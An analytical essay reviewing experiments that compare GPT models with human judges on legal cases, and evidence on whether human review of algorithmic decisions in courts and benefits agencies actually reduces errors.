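A trial court had convicted a senior commander of aiding war crimes by supporting an army that attacked civilians. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier decision saying that the prosecution didn't have to prove this, which supported the conviction, and others received one saying that it did. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later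 helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Horvat's regret had no bearing on the legal question. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

The biggest difference appeared when the precedent supported the conviction. The judges upheld it every time for Vuković, but only 40% of the time for Horvat. GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs for Vuković and in all 25 for Horvat. Across all four combinations of defendant and precedent, the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. GPT-4o was about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold a conviction when the precedent was against it, and the defendant's character made almost no difference. Spamann and Klöhn also tested 91 law students, who behaved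 much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

The judges had only an hour, and there were about eight of them for each combination. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. GPT-4o worked from summaries because the trial judgment was too long for it to process. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. The model still followed precedent on average, but a defendant such as Horvat gets only one decision, and that decision could differ from one run to the next.

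Posner and Saran later ran the case on newer models. Most still decided more like the students than the judges. A few responded to sympathy, but one of those was harsher to the sympathetic defendant.

### A car accident between two states

Judges rarely hear war crimes cases, so Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary dispute in *Silicon Formalism*, one that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had already given to 61 federal judges. In this case, Beatrice Parker was badly injured in a car her friend was driving. A court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would get all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 when the judges took part. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

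The answer depended on where the court sat. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a more open standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and the friends lived in the other, so the two tests always gave opposite answers. The experiment varied where the court sat, which state the accident happened in, and which friend was more sympathetic. GPT-5 decided each of the eight resulting versions 25 times.

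A decision counted as correct if it named the state the design had set as the answer for that version. The quality of the reasoning didn't affect the score.

| | Correct under Wyoming's rule | Correct under South Dakota's standard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 judges | 10 of 13 | 22 of 48 | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | none | all | 50% |

Of the judges' 29 departures from the expected answer, 26 came under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that these were all errors. Under that standard, courts weigh several connections, including the place of the injury, and may depart from the law of the shared home state. One judge chose Kansas law because the friends rented the car and had the accident there, and Parker was treated there. If that choice was permissible, GPT-5's perfect score in the South Dakota cases partly means that it applied an open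 standard the same way as the test's designers.

But discretion doesn't explain most of those departures. In 14 of the 26, the judge wrote that the friends lived in different states, because one of them had moved after the accident. The law looks at where they lived when it happened, so this was an ordinary legal mistake. If the other 12 departures all count as legitimate judgement, the judges' score rises to 44 out of 61, or 72%. That is much better than a coin toss but still well below GPT-5's score. (The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes at work.)

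GPT-4.1 chose the law of the friends' home state every time, even in Wyoming, where that was always wrong. If the experiment had used only South Dakota, GPT-4.1 would have had a perfect score without taking into account which state's law governed the choice. GPT-5 passed the harder test of switching when the court changed. Posner and Saran also checked whether the original study might have been in GPT-5's training data. GPT-5 couldn't identify the source of the materials, and several times it confidently credited them to the law professor Cass Sunstein, who had nothing to do with them.

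Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the study, also scored 100%. Developers have since released stronger models, but comparable tests of models from late 2026 are hard to find. Repeating this study's test with newer models would reveal little, because they can't score above 100%. A useful test would need harder cases, where people are less likely to agree on the answer.

### Following the law and judging well

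GPT-5 followed the law more closely than the judges did in the accident case, as GPT-4o had in the war-crimes appeal. Whether that makes a model a better judge depends on whether the judges had good reasons to depart from the law.

Horvat's regret is a good reason for a shorter sentence, but it doesn't change whether he committed the crime. A judge might have taken his later remorse as evidence of what he intended during the war, but none of the judges wrote that. None of them mentioned sympathy either, so the prosecution would have had nothing to appeal against. Most people would probably prefer GPT-4o's approach here, at least if they had lost the case.

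Parker's case is a better argument for discretion. Nebraska law was the expected answer for 54% of the judges, but 69% chose it. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges wanted to avoid the cap, which would have cost a disfigured woman two-thirds of her compensation. The sample is too small to be sure, but courts have often objected to such caps, and 14 state supreme courts have struck them down. On this interpretation, the judges recognised an injustice that the formal rule did not account for, and used the vagueness of South Dakota's standard to avoid it. The driver would disagree, since he would have to pay roughly half of the full award himself.

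Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professionals because it decided the war-crimes appeal much as students did, and nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals. This doesn't follow, because students may be better than judges at following a precedent on paper and still be unfit to run a trial, having never questioned a witness or managed a courtroom. GPT-4o also differed from the students in that it never discussed policy, which they did in 63% of their opinions.

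Whether discretion would help Ilse depends on the judge she gets. Suppose the benefit isn't available to anyone who has worked in the last three months. Ilse went back to the warehouse for two mornings to see whether she could manage, and had to be driven home. A strictly formalist judge would refuse her claim. A more flexible judge might hold that a failed attempt isn't "work". But a judge who thinks too many people claim disability benefits might use the same freedom to read another condition harshly and refuse someone who qualifies. A model that applied the rule literally would treat all these claimants alike, including those for whom the rule gives a bad result.

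Posner and Saran found it surprisingly difficult to get GPT-4o to exercise discretion. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to use a legal realist approach, it still upheld his conviction every time, but now defended the result with arguments about the realities of modern warfare.

### Posner's obstacles to an AI judge

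In a lecture on 16 April 2026, Posner gave three reasons why AI is unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

The plausible legal reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. GPT-4o's opinions as a "realist" illustrate this. But the judges who favoured Horvat didn't give their real reasons either, so this isn't a clear advantage for people. A model is easier to check in one respect, because researchers can change a single fact, run the case again a hundred times and see whether the outcome changes, which is impossible with a judge who has already decided the case.

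Posner also pointed out that judges belong to an institution. They work under higher courts, deal with courts elsewhere, and respond to political and social pressure. This is a strong objection to replacing a whole judiciary, since voters and politicians now influence the courts partly by choosing judges. It is much weaker when a model decides only one kind of small claim and the parties can appeal to a human court.

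The last obstacle is what Posner calls the "paradox of the official story". Judges justify their decisions as if the law alone had produced them, although other considerations often played a part. A model trained on those published justifications may learn how judges say they decide instead of how they do. Developers could try to correct this by training a model on what actually influences judges. But if its opinions were still written in the usual style, the parties would not see the real grounds for its decisions. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a system, even though many democracies accept judges who do something similar.

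When a case could go either way, Posner prefers to have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it". He wants a person whom others can challenge, which is close to what Tasioulas means by answerability. This preference isn't a claim about accuracy, because neither answer is the correct one in such a case.

### Stable answers and meaningful ones

Some judges already use chatbots for smaller questions. In an insurance case, Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeal judge, asked two of them whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Both said yes, and he suggested that such answers might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words.

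*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models aren't yet fit to help judges interpret legal texts, let alone to decide whole cases. It describes a reliability gap, where a model's answer may depend on details that should make no difference, and an epistemic gap, where even a stable answer may not measure what the judge wants to know.

Their evidence of unreliability includes a prenuptial agreement in which millions of dollars depended on how long the marriage had lasted. The wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later. Two other scholars had asked an OpenAI model which filing counted, and it favoured the second by more than 100 to 1. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to a later version, which favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. When they offered the two dates as options A and B,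 it nearly always picked A, regardless of the date. Answers to the trampoline question also changed with the wording. GPT-3.5 answered yes about twice as often as no after Newsom's question about the "ordinary meaning" of landscaping, but no six times as often as yes after "whats landscaping mean?"

Most of these failures come from old models. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs of Parker's case, and again when Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment. But the materials in Parker's case pointed fairly strongly to one answer, whereas a reasonable person could read the prenuptial agreement either way. A model may be consistent in clear cases and erratic in ambiguous ones, and people with good lawyers tend to settle the clear ones. A court could get consistent results by always using the same model and the same prompt wording, but as Grimmelmann and colleagues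 point out, that only makes an arbitrary choice permanent, since another wording might have reversed the answer.

Better engineering may not close the epistemic gap. Researchers can check a model's reading of ordinary words against a survey, and *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that the models it tested agreed only moderately with people. For a whole case, it is hard to say what to compare the model with. Adam Unikowsky, an American appellate lawyer, had the chatbot Claude decide 37 US Supreme Court cases, and it agreed with the Court in 27. He reported that Claude's analysis often persuaded him more than the Court's did, and he did not conclude that Claude was wrong in the other 10. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that the Court's decisions can then no longer serve as the measure of accuracy. The only test left is whether the reader finds the opinion convincing, which is also the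 weakness of Volokh's test.

Grimmelmann and colleagues add that a well-written opinion used to be some evidence that a person had worked through the law, but a model can now produce one without doing that work. Ebrahimi Afrouzi similarly objects to right results reached on the wrong grounds. He thinks no advance could answer his objection, while Grimmelmann and colleagues leave open that better methods might answer theirs.

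Experts can still spot a poor AI-written opinion by reading it closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners commented that a model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Results from 2025 models may not apply to current ones.

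### What a prepared file leaves out

Establishing the facts is the hardest part of many cases, but both of Posner and Saran's experiments began with the facts settled, so nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying. The war-crimes file contained an agreed statement of facts, and in Parker's case the participants took over from a judge who had fallen ill after writing his findings.

Ilse's appeal is mostly a dispute about facts. A doctor who examined her for twenty minutes writes that she can stand for an hour. Her son says she can't stand long enough to cook a meal. A judge could ask the doctor whether he saw her on a good day, and ask the son how often he is there. In the experiments, GPT-5 received everything at once and couldn't ask questions. It might be good at questioning people, and judges may be worse at spotting lies than they think, but the experiments don't provide evidence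 of either.

The files were also unusually complete, each with competent arguments from both sides that identified the legal issue. Ilse has no lawyer, and she may not know that her bad days matter to her case. A model that decides well between two good briefs could still decide her case badly if it relied on the agency's well-organised file and her two handwritten pages.

The researchers didn't write the briefs to exploit a model's weaknesses, either. If lawyers knew which model would decide a case, they could try fifty versions of an argument on it and file the one that won most often. Lawyers also learn human judges' preferences, but they can't test a case on the judge beforehand. A model that is stable in an experiment may be much less stable when one party is searching for wording that changes its decision.

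Testing how well a model answers new legal questions is even harder, because scoring requires an agreed answer and there isn't one until a court decides. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap on damages because it violated the right to a jury trial. A model that applied the cap correctly in 2018 would have been following the law, but the experiment didn't include the question of whether the cap was constitutional. Researchers could use real cases instead, but most disputes end without a published decision, and when there is one, it may have been in the model's training data.

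Posner and Saran suggest letting AI decide low-stakes disputes where the rules apply mechanically and the public accepts that, with human judges reviewing the decisions. They think people should keep ultimate control because public agreement on a rule can break down later. That is a reasonable inference from their results, but it depends on reviewers noticing when a correctly applied rule has produced a bad decision.

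## Whether human oversight changes the outcome

Posner and Saran would let AI decide simple disputes as long as human judges review the results, and EU law relies on people similarly. Article 22 of the GDPR treats a decision differently if a person has properly considered it, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to override the system. Both provisions rest on the assumption that this person will stop some of the system's mistakes without adding too many of their own. Researchers have tested that assumption on students, professionals and sitting judges, and have often found it to be wrong.

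### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine. The rest either require that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice or call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

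An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Green wrote this before European courts made the tactic harder to use, in the Uber and SCHUFA cases. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites many experiments in which people rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. When police officers in London checked the matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

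Policies that call for meaningful oversight usually require the overseer to be able to disagree with the system, to understand it and to consider all the relevant information. Green points out that judges can already disagree with a risk score. In several experiments, explanations meant to help people understand a system made them trust its wrong recommendations more. Automation bias can persist even after training and explicit instructions to check the system's work.

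Green also objects that human oversight can shift blame onto the reviewer. Suppose Ilse's agency buys scoring software that handles back injuries badly, and a caseworker signs her refusal. If a newspaper asks, the agency can answer that a trained official made the final decision, even though the caseworker didn't choose the software, set the threshold or decide how many files to review each day. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, similarly objects that reviewers carry the responsibility without the power. Green adds that a promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt software that nobody would trust by itself. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs constant correction.

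Green finds the same false comfort in the *Loomis* judgment, which let judges use a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. He argues that if a judge would have passed the same sentence without the score, there is no reason to use it, and if the score improves sentences, it must be changing some of them. These options are slightly less distinct than he suggests, since a surprising score could prompt a judge to reread the file and find a good reason she had missed for a different sentence. But the score would still have changed the sentence, which is the influence the court wanted to limit.

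### How good a reviewer has to be

Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A caseworker reviews all of them and corrects 40 of the 100 mistakes, but she also wrongly reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which is 45. Although she did much better than chance, 105 decisions are now wrong instead of 100, made up of 60 of the original mistakes and 45 new ones.

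The general condition is easy to derive. Let e be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, c the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she reverses. Before the review, the error rate is e. Afterwards, it is (1 − c)·e for the mistakes she missed, plus f·(1 − e) for the ones she added. The review reduces the total only if

c·e > f·(1 − e)

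If a system is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if they are more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. The caseworker in our example was only eight times as likely (40% against 5%), so their review would slightly increase the number of errors.

The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. If the system makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the same caseworker corrects 8 of them but wrongly reverses 49 of the 980 correct decisions. That leaves 61 mistakes, about three times as many as the system made alone. If the system makes 300 mistakes, the same caseworker reduces the total to 215.

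A reviewer who reverses decisions at random has equal values of c and f, so she helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time. About 85% of the fraud accusations made by Michigan's MiDAS software were wrong, so a reviewer who tossed a coin over each one would have cut the error rate to about 50%.

Like Huq's argument about appeals, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the 40 corrections all restore benefits and the 45 new mistakes are all wrongful payments, the review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.125 times as bad as a wrongful payment. If the new mistakes are also wrongful refusals, the review is not worthwhile, because it causes more of them than it corrects. An agency could avoid that risk by letting reviewers overturn refusals but not awards.

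The calculation also assumes that the caseworker reviews every decision. She could instead review only the 200 with the software's lowest confidence scores. If those contain 60 of the 100 mistakes, then at the same rates she would correct 24 mistakes and add 7, and the total would fall to 83. She would also have five times as long for each file, so her rates would probably improve. However, nobody would review the decisions with higher scores, which contain the other 40 mistakes.

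The calculation leaves out two more things. A reviewer who notices that the software keeps misjudging back injuries can get it fixed for everyone, which may be worth more than all her individual corrections. Her rates can also change, because overseers tend to lose skill when the system rarely fails.

### What judges do with a risk score

Most of the evidence comes from American criminal courts and predates 2025. The tools studied are also simpler than the word "AI" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and points out that most risk scores in use come from traditional statistics, such as a points table with nine factors.

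In laboratory studies, ordinary people predict whether a defendant will offend again, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In a 2019 study by Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the score alone. When the risk was high, the score also affected their treatment of black and white defendants differently. In another 2019 experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the machine's advice.

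Judges often override scores. Unlike volunteers in experiments, they have a case file and may be blamed if a defendant commits a murder. Green cites Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, one of several American studies in which judges frequently rejected recommendations to release people and detained them instead. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a later study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that a sentencing score's influence on judges in Virginia declined over time, the opposite of what automation bias would lead one to expect.

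Frequent overrides could mean that judges know something relevant that the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges there rejected 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

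A lenient judge will see more released defendants go wrong than a strict one, even if she is better at judging people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores instead. (For the defendants she jailed, they had to estimate the outcome by comparing judges, much as the 2018 bail study did.)

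On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct before trial, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ten per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges had similar politics and experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, so counting overrides wouldn't have told them apart. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the bad judges put more weight on demographic facts, including race. The bad judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After they heard the case of someone arrested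 for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by roughly 12 percentage points. The good judges showed no such reaction and were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The sample had only 62 judges, and only a handful were good, so these descriptions of the good ones are suggestive at best. The average result is more reliable and supports Green's claim that the power to override a machine isn't enough, though a tenth of the judges did what supporters of oversight hope for.

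### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

To measure how a score affects judges' decisions, researchers have to withhold it at random, because comparing judges who all have the score can't show its effect. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first such trial of a bail score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between releasing an arrested person on a signature and requiring a cash deposit. The software calculated a score and a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw them only in a random selection of cases.

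The counts come from an earlier version of the paper.

| | Judge didn't see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| More lenient than the recommendation | 195 (21%) | 162 (17%) |
| Harsher than the recommendation | 89 (9%) | 70 (7%) |

The judge made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation, and seeing it added less than six percentage points. Without the left-hand column, the right-hand one would look like heavy reliance on the machine. Anyone who measures rubber-stamping by how often an official agrees with the software, at Ilse's agency for example, also needs to know how often the official would have agreed without it.

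The score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

This need not contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies compared different things. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm each judge's own release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. In Dane County the algorithm came with its own harsh cut-off for demanding cash. A score can rank people well and still produce bad decisions if officials set the cut-off in the wrong place. Reviewers who correct for a bad cut-off are useful, though it would be simpler to change the cut-off.

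Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this evidence that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign of over-reliance. This is good evidence against the fear that judges will simply follow the score. In Green's defence, I would be more cautious about applying it to benefits offices, because a caseworker with four hundred files and a manager may lack a judge's standing to ignore a score.

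This kind of pressure does affect judges in close cases. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to the recommendation reducing the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who could point to it if the defendant committed another crime. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe the opposite case, where a judge hesitates to overrule a high-risk score because the recommendation has become the default and departing from it carries a risk. In both cases, the score changes the consequences the judge might face for a decision, whether or not it adds information about the defendant.

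### When the advice is discriminatory

Supporters of oversight often hope that a person will notice when an AI system is biased. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked them to choose whom to hire or lend to, with help from an AI system. The researchers had programmed the system to be either fair or discriminatory, according to the Commission.

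The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

These people departed from the software's advice in 45% of cases, but they rejected fair advice as readily as biased advice, so their decisions did not single out the bias. A regulator who judged oversight by the number of overrides would have overestimated its effect. One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. There may be a legitimate reason for software to recommend Marco over Giulia, and the bias shows only when somebody compares hundreds of recommendations. That comparison is a job for an auditor, and it is unfair to expect it of a loan officer reviewing one application.

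### People and machines as a team

Bail and lending might be unusual, so it helps to look across fields. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses in tasks that involved making a decision and gains in those that involved creating something. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better than the person, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone.

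The error condition may explain this. If a system is usually right, most departures from it will be mistakes unless the person can tell which cases are the exceptions. Wilson and colleagues conclude that better models may lead to worse combined results. They use "humanwashing" to mean advertising a human in the loop without evidence of what that human achieves.

The meta-analysis compares the human-machine team with whichever partner performs better alone, which is a demanding standard. A team can fail it and still beat the unaided official who would otherwise decide. If a court will keep its human judges regardless, the relevant comparison is with an unaided judge, whereas an agency choosing between supervised and unsupervised software needs to know how the team compares with the software alone.

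### Law students with a language model

A study from July 2026 allows both comparisons. If a defendant doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the court can give a default judgment for the creditor. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. The court's lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had given judgment. In 4%, a major defect, such as a claim brought too late, should have prevented judgment. In another 10%, the court should have awarded a smaller sum, and in 32% it should have required the creditor to correct errors first. The court already had qualified human reviewers with full authority to reject requests. In a sample of 92 requests,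 six had defects that should have led to rejection, and the reviewers rejected none of the six.

The researchers built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on, which the reviewer can see highlighted in the original document. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the reviews came from students who had the assistant.

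Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on average across the seven requirements, and 25.9% faster.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

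The assistant clearly helped the students, but it is much less certain that the students improved on the assistant's work. Students using the assistant beat the assistant alone by only one to three points on four of these requirements and did worse on the other, and their overall advantage wasn't statistically significant. Still, adding the students didn't lower performance in the way the meta-analysis would predict. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

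The design probably explains part of this. Finding the date of a last payment in 55 pages takes a long time, but checking a highlighted line that states it takes only a few seconds. Clyde argues that if an organisation had enough people to review every decision faithfully, those people could make the decisions themselves. That is true when checking takes as long as deciding, but here checking was much faster.

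No single line in Ilse's file proves that she can't work. Her case depends on weighing a doctor's letter against her son's account, and a citation shows where a statement appears but not how credible it is. A quotation also can't show what the assistant failed to find. Students missed half of the defects in the evidence of who owned a debt, with or without help, though there were only six such defects. The students also had more time than court staff and worked from an explicit checklist, which the court's own procedure lacks.

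### Whether helping a judge is safer than replacing one

Most rules for courts assume that AI is acceptable as an assistant but not as a judge. Some legal scholars disagree. They argue that a judge who works with AI on the same task gradually stops deciding, so the court hands over the decision without admitting it. In their view, this happens because she sees the machine's answer before forming her own, loses practice, and finds it hard to spot the machine's mistakes, which differ from those a person would make.

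Openly handing legal decisions to a machine would draw more scrutiny than giving judges a tool to assist them. A legislature that wanted an automated small-claims court would have to pass a law, and critics would demand to know the error rate. A court can acquire an assistive tool through ordinary purchasing, because people assume the judge will catch its mistakes. If she doesn't, the machine is in effect deciding cases without the tests the public would have required for an automated court.

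As a remedy, these scholars propose that the court split a case into smaller tasks and give each to either a judge or a machine, instead of having them share one task. Software could sort incoming documents, transcribe hearings and remove names before publication, since none of this needs a judge. People would assess witnesses and apply the law. Where a task can't be split, somebody should decide openly who does it, even if that means keeping AI out.

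At Ilse's agency, software would collect her hospital records, check her contributions and type up her phone call. A caseworker would then decide whether she can work, with no score on the screen. The advantage is that everyone would know who is responsible for each part. The agency that installed the software would be at fault if the software fetched another woman's records, and the caseworker would be at fault for misreading the right ones.

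The boundary is harder to draw than the proposal suggests, since choosing which records to fetch already shapes the decision. A strict division would also rule out some useful help. In the Los Angeles study, the students and the assistant worked on the same question and did better than the students alone. Without that help, defendants who never came to court would have been worse off. It seems more sensible to separate the work of people and machines where a reviewer can't check the machine's answer, and to let it overlap where she can check it quickly.

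Dividing the work doesn't remove the need for tests, either. If nobody reviews the transcripts, somebody has to establish beforehand how often they are wrong. Crootof (2019) also warns, in *Cyborg Justice*, that whenever judges work with software, the rules written into the program become harder to change. Some of the Los Angeles judges are considering reading the hearsay rules more strictly. They could do so immediately, but an assistant built on the older reading would keep approving cases until somebody rewrote it.

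### Conditions under which oversight works

The defence of oversight requires only some arrangement in which reviewers are good enough, even if the average reviewer is not, and there are examples. A tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm, and the judge in Dane County did better than the score. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine lists similar successes alongside failures and argues that the law should require tests of oversight instead of assuming that it works.

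Most obviously, reviewers need enough time. The Los Angeles lawyers had four minutes for a dozen requirements, which would be too little even with more training. An agency that saves time by reviewing only the least certain cases should still check a random sample of the rest, or it would never learn about mistakes in cases the software rated as certain.

Officials also need the authority to override, and they may have it on paper but be afraid to use it. One deterrent is the memo that Ilse's caseworker has to write before granting a high-scoring claim. Asking for a short reason whether the claim is granted or refused would remove the imbalance. A quota of overrides would be a mistake because it would push reviewers to reverse correct decisions. There are many more correct decisions than incorrect ones, so even a small rise in f would create many errors.

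A reviewer also needs information that the machine didn't have. If the caseworker sees only the data that went into the score, she can do little except repeat the calculation less accurately. She could learn about the days in bed by phoning Ilse. Writing down a provisional view before she sees the score would protect her judgement from its influence. It would also show how often she and the machine agree independently, which the Wisconsin trial had to withhold scores to measure. Extra information doesn't always improve decisions, since the weaker bail judges had the same extra facts as the good ones and used them badly.

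The agency should therefore record overrides and their outcomes. Angelova and colleagues could identify the good judges only because the court had kept years of scores, decisions and outcomes. An agency with such records could assign hard cases to its best reviewers and retrain the others. Courts have less freedom to do this, because taking discretion away from a sitting judge would threaten judicial independence. Benefits agencies have a different problem because nobody observes whether a person they refused could have worked.

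An audit can avoid this problem by using files whose answers a panel of experienced staff has already agreed on. The auditor mixes some wrong recommendations and some right ones into the caseworker's normal work, then counts how many of each she reverses. That gives estimates of c and f, which, together with the system's error rate, show whether her review does more good than harm. But if she reverses 5 of 100 correct recommendations, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. With a system that is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer who catches 40% of its mistakes, the break-even point for f is about 4.4%, so an audit of that size couldn't show whether she was helping. An agency would need to test many hundreds of files with correct recommendations, probably by pooling the results of a whole office.

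Green would require evidence like this before an agency buys the software. Under what he calls institutional oversight, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the planned human review works. It must then publish the justification for public review and approval before it can use the system. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, as Green thinks it should. But the process would be slow, and an agency with a good consultant could write a persuasive justification for almost any system. The rule would work better if approval expired after a few years, because a reviewer who improves on today's software may only add mistakes to the results of its successor.

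## Whether people want a human to decide, and whether they can choose one

Some people would want a person to decide their case even if software made fewer mistakes. Supporters of a right to a human decision often rely on this preference, and critics call it a prejudice. Either way, the preference does little for someone like Ilse unless she can choose to have a person decide.

### What people tell pollsters

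In July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, a loan, a job, a college place or priority for a medical procedure. Around half wanted no AI in these decisions, and only 26% would let it assist with parole.

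The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* seems to contradict this. In it, 43% said they would prefer an AI judge to a human one in a court hearing, as did a majority of those the justice system had mistreated. But Rutgers asked what AI should be allowed to do, while Harris asked people to compare it with a human judge. The Harris poll also asked which groups the courts are biased against, and if that question came first, some people were thinking about biased judges when they chose AI.

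Other polls let people choose a human and AI together. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans about medical scans, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone, even if the AI was provably more accurate. Most people may therefore care more about involving a person than about excluding AI. This preference could lead to worse results, since adding a person to a more accurate system often lowers its accuracy.

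### The fairness gap

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how much the decision-maker matters compared with the rest of the procedure, which a poll can't show. Each American participant read one story about a man called John Smith, who was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera in arbitration, refused bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories also varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. The stories described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

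| Effect on the fairness rating | First study (1,710 people, all three cases) | Second study (5,086 people, bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing and an understandable decision raised the algorithm's fairness ratings about as much as the human judge's. In the second study, the two together added 0.58 points, the same as the gap between the human judge and the algorithm. People therefore rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A human judge who offered both would still be rated fairer. This matters for Ilse because many officials decide on paper and explain their decisions in two lines.

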